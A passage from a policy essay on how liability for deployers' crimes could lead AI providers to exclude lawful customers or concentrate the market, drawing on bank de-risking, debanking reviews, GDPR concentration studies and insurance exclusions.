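Most customers with zero-retention contracts presumably have nothing to hide. A hospital that keeps patients' records away from its software supplier may be following the law. If courts treated every such contract as deliberate blindness, providers would have to store much confidential material from lawful customers to find a few violators.

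The law could focus on alerts instead. If software flags an account for signs of severe fraud, the provider has had a warning, even if its staff cannot read the messages. A statute could treat the alert like a red flag in export control and require the provider to ask for an explanation or suspend the account. By itself, this would encourage providers to set their classifiers to raise fewer alerts, so the statute would also need to require a minimum level of automated checking. Hamdani would similarly accept a knowledge standard only alongside a duty to monitor.

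Another possibility is to require stricter identity checks for customers that want less monitoring. Providers already approve zero-retention customers individually, so they could ask each one to prove who it is, what it does and which licences it holds. A hospital could do this easily, but the sham adviser would have to pass the check or let the provider keep its messages.

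## Who loses access and who gains market power

A provider that cannot tell a few violators from its lawful customers may refuse a whole group of customers. Nobody has measured how often penalties would lead AI providers to do this, because most such penalties are still proposals. For more than a decade, banks have faced large fines for handling illegal payments, and economists have measured some of what their customers lost.

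### Banks that dropped other banks

A small bank in Moldova usually cannot send dollars abroad by itself. It keeps an account with a large international bank, called a correspondent, which makes the payment. The correspondent rarely deals with the Moldovan bank's customers, but the authorities may penalise it for handling those customers' illegal payments.

In June 2014 American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for moving money in breach of sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion.

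Correspondent banks were already closing accounts by then. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) uses data from SWIFT, the network that carries most cross-border payment messages. It reports that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The number of country pairs with a direct link fell from 10,800 to 9,800. Trade Treasury Payments (2026) reports that about a quarter of correspondent relationships had been lost by 2022, and that the decline has slowed since.

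Penalties were not the only reason banks ended correspondent relationships. In a 2017 survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks said they had done so because their business strategy had changed, about a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, and 22% mentioned compliance or reputation. But the cost of checking a customer reduces the profit from serving it, so low profitability is not an entirely separate explanation. In *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, Borchert, de Haas and colleagues report a 2019 survey of about 90 local banks. Of these, 67% blamed the withdrawals on relationships that brought in too little business to justify the extra checks, and 51% blamed stricter enforcement.

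Countries with a long record of weak controls on money laundering lost 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondent banks than average, though Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary. A careful bank in one of those countries could still lose its account because of other banks there.

Borchert and colleagues also compared exports from 17 countries in the year before the BNP Paribas fine and the year after. Export growth was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in countries that lost many correspondent banks than in those that lost few. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Russia's economic crisis began in the same period.

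*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same economists, deals with this problem better. It followed individual firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020, comparing exporters near a bank branch that had lost a correspondent with exporters in places where no branch had. The two groups' exports had followed similar trends before the loss. After it, the affected firms were less likely to export, and those that did exported less. Domestic sales made up for only some of the lost exports, and the firms eventually laid off workers. In the version due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

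Some of the withdrawal was probably justified. Moldova lost 56% of its correspondent banks between 2011 and 2016, but banks there and in Latvia had helped launder at least $20 billion. The studies measure what exporters lost, not how much crime the withdrawal prevented, so they cannot show whether it did more harm than good.

The exporters dealt with the correspondent banks only indirectly, as customers of their customers. Similarly, an AI provider that dropped a software platform would cut off every business that had built on that platform. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to deliberate violations, yet its punishment made other banks more cautious about customers they merely could not vouch for. A knowledge standard may therefore prevent less over-exclusion than its wording suggests, at least when fines are huge and suppliers are unsure what a prosecutor will treat as knowledge.

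### Closed accounts in Britain and the United States

Money transfer companies had similar trouble. In 2013, a few months after American authorities fined HSBC $1.9 billion over money laundering, Barclays decided to close the accounts of many British money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis in Britain relied on to send money to their families. Dahabshiil sued under competition law and won a temporary order that kept its account open, and the two companies later agreed on a transition period. Barclays could decide that the business was not worth the risk without believing that Dahabshiil had done anything wrong.

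Figures for ordinary accounts are harder to interpret. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), collected data on account closures in 2023. In the middle range of that data, providers closed up to 3.4% of personal accounts and 6.9% of business accounts in a year, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*. The FCA found that by far the most common reasons were that an account was dormant or that the bank had concerns about financial crime. Closing a dormant account harms almost nobody, and the published figures do not show how many of the customers suspected of financial crime were innocent.

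In October 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a review of the nine largest, based on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. All nine had policies that may have restricted customers because of their beliefs or lawful business, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The sectors involved included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

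But the OCC could not determine how common such refusals were or what they cost customers (Brown, 2026, *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*). The review followed an order from President Trump, who was suing JPMorgan Chase over closed accounts. Banking experts saw political motives in the findings, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026).

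The review is weak evidence about penalties, because most of the restrictions concerned the banks' reputations. Limits on digital assets were a partial exception, since banks often attributed them to financial crime, according to preliminary findings from the OCC (2025). JPMorgan Chase also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious, though the bank has an interest in saying so because it would like less scrutiny.

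The cases are more useful as a warning about discretion. PNC staff objected to a media company's conservative owners before the bank refused the company credit. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify a refusal but fears that banks could also use them as a pretext. An AI provider with a legal duty to screen deployers would have a similar pretext for refusing a customer it disliked.

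### AI customers that providers already refuse

AI providers turn away many lawful customers even where they face no penalty for deployers' offences. Anthropic does not offer its services in some countries, including China. Since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half owned by businesses from those countries, wherever those companies operate. A Singaporean furniture shop with a Chinese parent company would lose access even if it only wanted to write product descriptions. Ownership is relatively easy to check but is a poor guide to what a customer will do. Anthropic has security reasons for the rule, so we can't infer from it how many customers Anthropic would drop if it faced fines.

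Providers also reserve some of their most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for customers they have vetted. A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in hospital software may have just as good a use for such a model, but a provider can more easily check a security company that has a contract, a legal department and a list of clients. Identity checks for individuals would help, but they wouldn't show whether someone will report a flaw or exploit it.

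Some customers lose access by mistake, like those whose bans Anthropic overturned on appeal. The company's figures do not include how long their accounts were closed or what they lost. Nobody appears to have measured the losses caused by the country restrictions or vetted access. A provider could start by publishing how many business accounts it closes, why, and how long it takes on average to restore one.

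### Reasons, appeals and duties to serve

One remedy is to make suppliers explain why they are ending a service. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, British payment companies must usually give customers 90 days' notice before ending the service, with enough detail for them to understand the reason. They must also tell customers about any rights they have, according to Financial Institutions News' *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*.

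Ninety days' notice would give a deployer time to move its product to another model, but it could also let the sham investment adviser, which takes $100,000 a month, take another $300,000. An AI rule would therefore need exceptions for suspected fraud and for dangers such as hacking. These exceptions would cover many of the customers who most need an explanation, since suspected crime is already one of the two main reasons banks give for closing accounts. One compromise would be to suspend the account immediately and explain the decision after a few days, leaving out details that would help a fraudster evade detection.

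An independent appeal would protect honest deployers better than the provider's own review. Britain's Financial Ombudsman received around 4,000 complaints about account closures and refusals in one financial year, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. An AI ombudsman would need technical staff and access to confidential conversations. It would also have to decide cases quickly, because a small company whose product depends on one model might not survive a six-month wait.

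Appeals create a further problem under strict liability. If the ombudsman restores a deployer that the provider had banned, and the deployer then commits fraud, it would be unfair to fine the provider for obeying. The law would have to shield the provider from penalties for customers restored on appeal, at least until new evidence appeared.

A duty to serve is hard to combine with liability for what customers do, since a company cannot fairly be punished for serving someone it has no right to refuse. In the early twentieth century, some American prosecutors argued that telephone and telegraph companies should cut off illegal bookmakers. Several courts refused to hold the companies responsible because, as common carriers, they had to serve anyone who paid and had no right to judge their customers' morals, though other courts disagreed.

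A legal right to service does not guarantee access. People in Britain who do not qualify for a standard bank account have a right to a basic one, but in the middle range of the FCA's 2023 data, providers declined up to 35.7% of applications. Some applicants may have been ineligible or failed identity checks. For AI, a general duty to serve would force a provider to supply powerful models to customers it reasonably distrusts. A narrower duty could require providers to supply only ordinary models, and only to deployers that had passed a standard check.

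Courts can also protect access by refusing to impose liability. When a tenant injured in a gang shootout sued the owner of a California mobile home park for renting to gang members, the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim. It feared that landlords would turn away families because of their ethnicity, clothes or teenage children. But this approach prevents an injured person from recovering from the landlord, even if the gang member has no money.

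### The cost of compliance and the size of providers

Deployers depend more on fair treatment when they have few suppliers to choose from. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. American competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give 2,770, which is above the 1,800 level where the authorities consider a market highly concentrated. But the leaders can change quickly. Menlo estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%.

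Penalties could increase market concentration because some compliance costs hardly depend on a provider's size. Suppose it costs $20 million a year to build detection tools, employ investigators and deal with regulators. That is 0.1% of revenue for a provider that takes in $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The gap would be narrower in practice, because a small provider would need fewer investigators and would buy some of this work from specialists.

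The best evidence on compliance and concentration comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. A week after enforcement began, websites' links to these vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration rose by 17%, mostly because of Google and Facebook.

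Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but not in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most:

| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to all vendors | Down 15% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration of all vendors | Up 17% | Back to earlier level |
| Links to advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration of advertising vendors | Up 25% | Up 6% |

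The early figures are more reliable, because websites had been adding vendors for years and Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group for the later months. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have gone back to smaller vendors once they saw little risk of being fined. If so, a law that regulators actually enforced could have a more lasting effect. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues also found that concentration rose after the GDPR, as Google gained market share and most vendors lost it.

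The study's findings apply only partly to AI. It measured which suppliers websites chose, but not what compliance cost each supplier or whether prices rose. The websites were like deployers, dropping small suppliers to reduce their own legal risk. That suggests a law penalising only deployers could also concentrate the market, because a hospital or bank worried about liability would choose the best-known model.

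Correspondent banking gives some support to the worry about fixed costs. Correspondent relationships are expensive to maintain, and the five largest American banks hold 92% of the country's trade finance claims, according to research that Borchert and colleagues cite. But that figure does not show how much of the banks' share resulted from penalties.

A legislature could exempt small AI providers or give them a cheaper way to comply. The objection is that fraudsters would move to the exempt providers. A basic identity check for every provider, with more monitoring as sales grow, would reduce this problem without removing it.

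### A blacklist that every provider uses

Providers could split the cost of screening by sharing a list of banned deployers, like the MATCH database for merchants. But one provider's mistake would then do much more damage.

Suppose 50,000 honest financial firms each apply to three providers, and each provider wrongly rejects 1% of them. If the mistakes are independent, only one firm in a million loses access to all three, so probably none of the 50,000 does. If the providers share a list and honour each other's decisions, a single mistake shuts a firm out of all three, and about 3% of the firms, or 1,485, lose access.

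Real mistakes would not be fully independent, because providers' detectors would often misread the same unusual business in the same way. The list is therefore somewhat less harmful than the example suggests, but separate decisions would not fully protect such businesses either.

A shared list would also give each provider more power over its customers. A deployer that complained about a price increase would know that its supplier could report it to the other providers. Competing providers that agree on whom to refuse may also break antitrust law. A regulator could run the list instead, accept only evidence of specific offences, and let firms challenge an entry before or soon after it takes effect. Providers could investigate a listed firm rather than ban it automatically.

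### Providers that compete with their customers

Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets, and the earlier example of a single deployer helps explain why. In that example, a fully liable provider refused to support a service worth $1,000 because its $50 margin did not cover the $200 of expected harm. If the provider offered the service itself, it could keep up to $1,000 and would still expect to pay only $200.

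The provider might enter the deployer's market even if it is worse at the job. Suppose the deployer knows its industry well and offers a service with a net value of $800, while the provider's own version creates only $600 of value before harm is counted. The provider would still gain up to $400 after paying for the harm, so it would replace the deployer's service with one worth half as much. If the provider could identify the deployer's risk and add $200 to the price, it would have less reason to enter.

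A provider's entry into its customers' market might also make the service safer, because the provider would see the whole product, control its safeguards and be unable to blame anybody else. Providers have many other reasons to enter these markets, since successful deployers show them where the profits are, so it would be hard to prove that liability had caused a particular move.

Providers can already restrict access to their models to weaken competitors. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at short notice. Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, did not claim that Windsurf had broken the law, and many companies would hesitate to supply a rival. Under a penalty scheme, however, a provider could present such a decision as a precaution against liability, and outsiders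 would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. Requiring providers to apply the same screening rules to competitors as to other customers would help, provided that a regulator could inspect the records.

### Fewer open models

Open weights protect deployers against both exclusion and high prices. A business that every provider has refused can run an open model itself or pay another company to host one.

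If developers had to pay for whatever users did with their open models, many would stop releasing them. They could not reduce the penalties by monitoring users, or recover them by raising prices, because most downloads are free. With fewer open models, providers of closed models would face less competition, even though the penalties applied to everyone equally.

Supporters of liability can reply that some models are too dangerous to release. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. Altman's company competes with those models, which is a reason to ask for evidence about particular capabilities, though not to assume he is wrong. A rule requiring testing before release could restrict a model that is very good at hacking while leaving a small translation model alone, whereas a penalty for every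 user's crime would threaten both.

National penalties would be a poor way to keep open models from fraudsters, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded and a foreign developer with no assets in the country could ignore a fine. A legislature could instead place duties on the companies that host open models for paying customers, which would let developers keep releasing weights. But deployers that host a model themselves would have no supplier watching them, so their own liability would be the only check on them.

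### What exempting providers would cost

Exempting providers can also distort the market. If a deployer causes $200 of expected harm and cannot pay, its victims in effect subsidise the provider's sale. The largest provider receives the most subsidy because it has the most customers, but it need not receive more per customer, so the subsidy does not favour size in the way that fixed compliance costs do. It does put careful providers at a disadvantage. If a safer model cost $30 more per deployer and prevented $150 of harm to strangers, deployers that would never pay for the harm would have no financial reason to buy it.

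Exempting providers leaves honest deployers with risks that they may not be able to pass on. Providers' contracts cap what deployers can recover, and insurance may not cover the rest. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that insure against professional mistakes and claims against company directors. A licensed advisory firm with such an exclusion might have to pay nearly all of a large claim over false figures that its model generated.

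Deployers may still be able to get insurance despite these clauses, because insurers can choose whether to use them and some specialists have begun selling cover for AI errors. There seems to be no public data on how many small deployers have lost cover or what replacement cover costs.

Insurers have good reason to be careful, because one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims, costing $2 million, and will almost never receive more than 130. If a single flaw causes all the losses, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, costing $200 million. The expected cost is $2 million in both cases, but only a large insurer could survive a $200 million loss.

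A large provider may be better able than thousands of small businesses to bear the losses caused by flaws in its model, which favours making the provider responsible for those flaws. The argument doesn't extend to the sham adviser's fraud, which is not a flaw in the model and which no insurer would knowingly cover.
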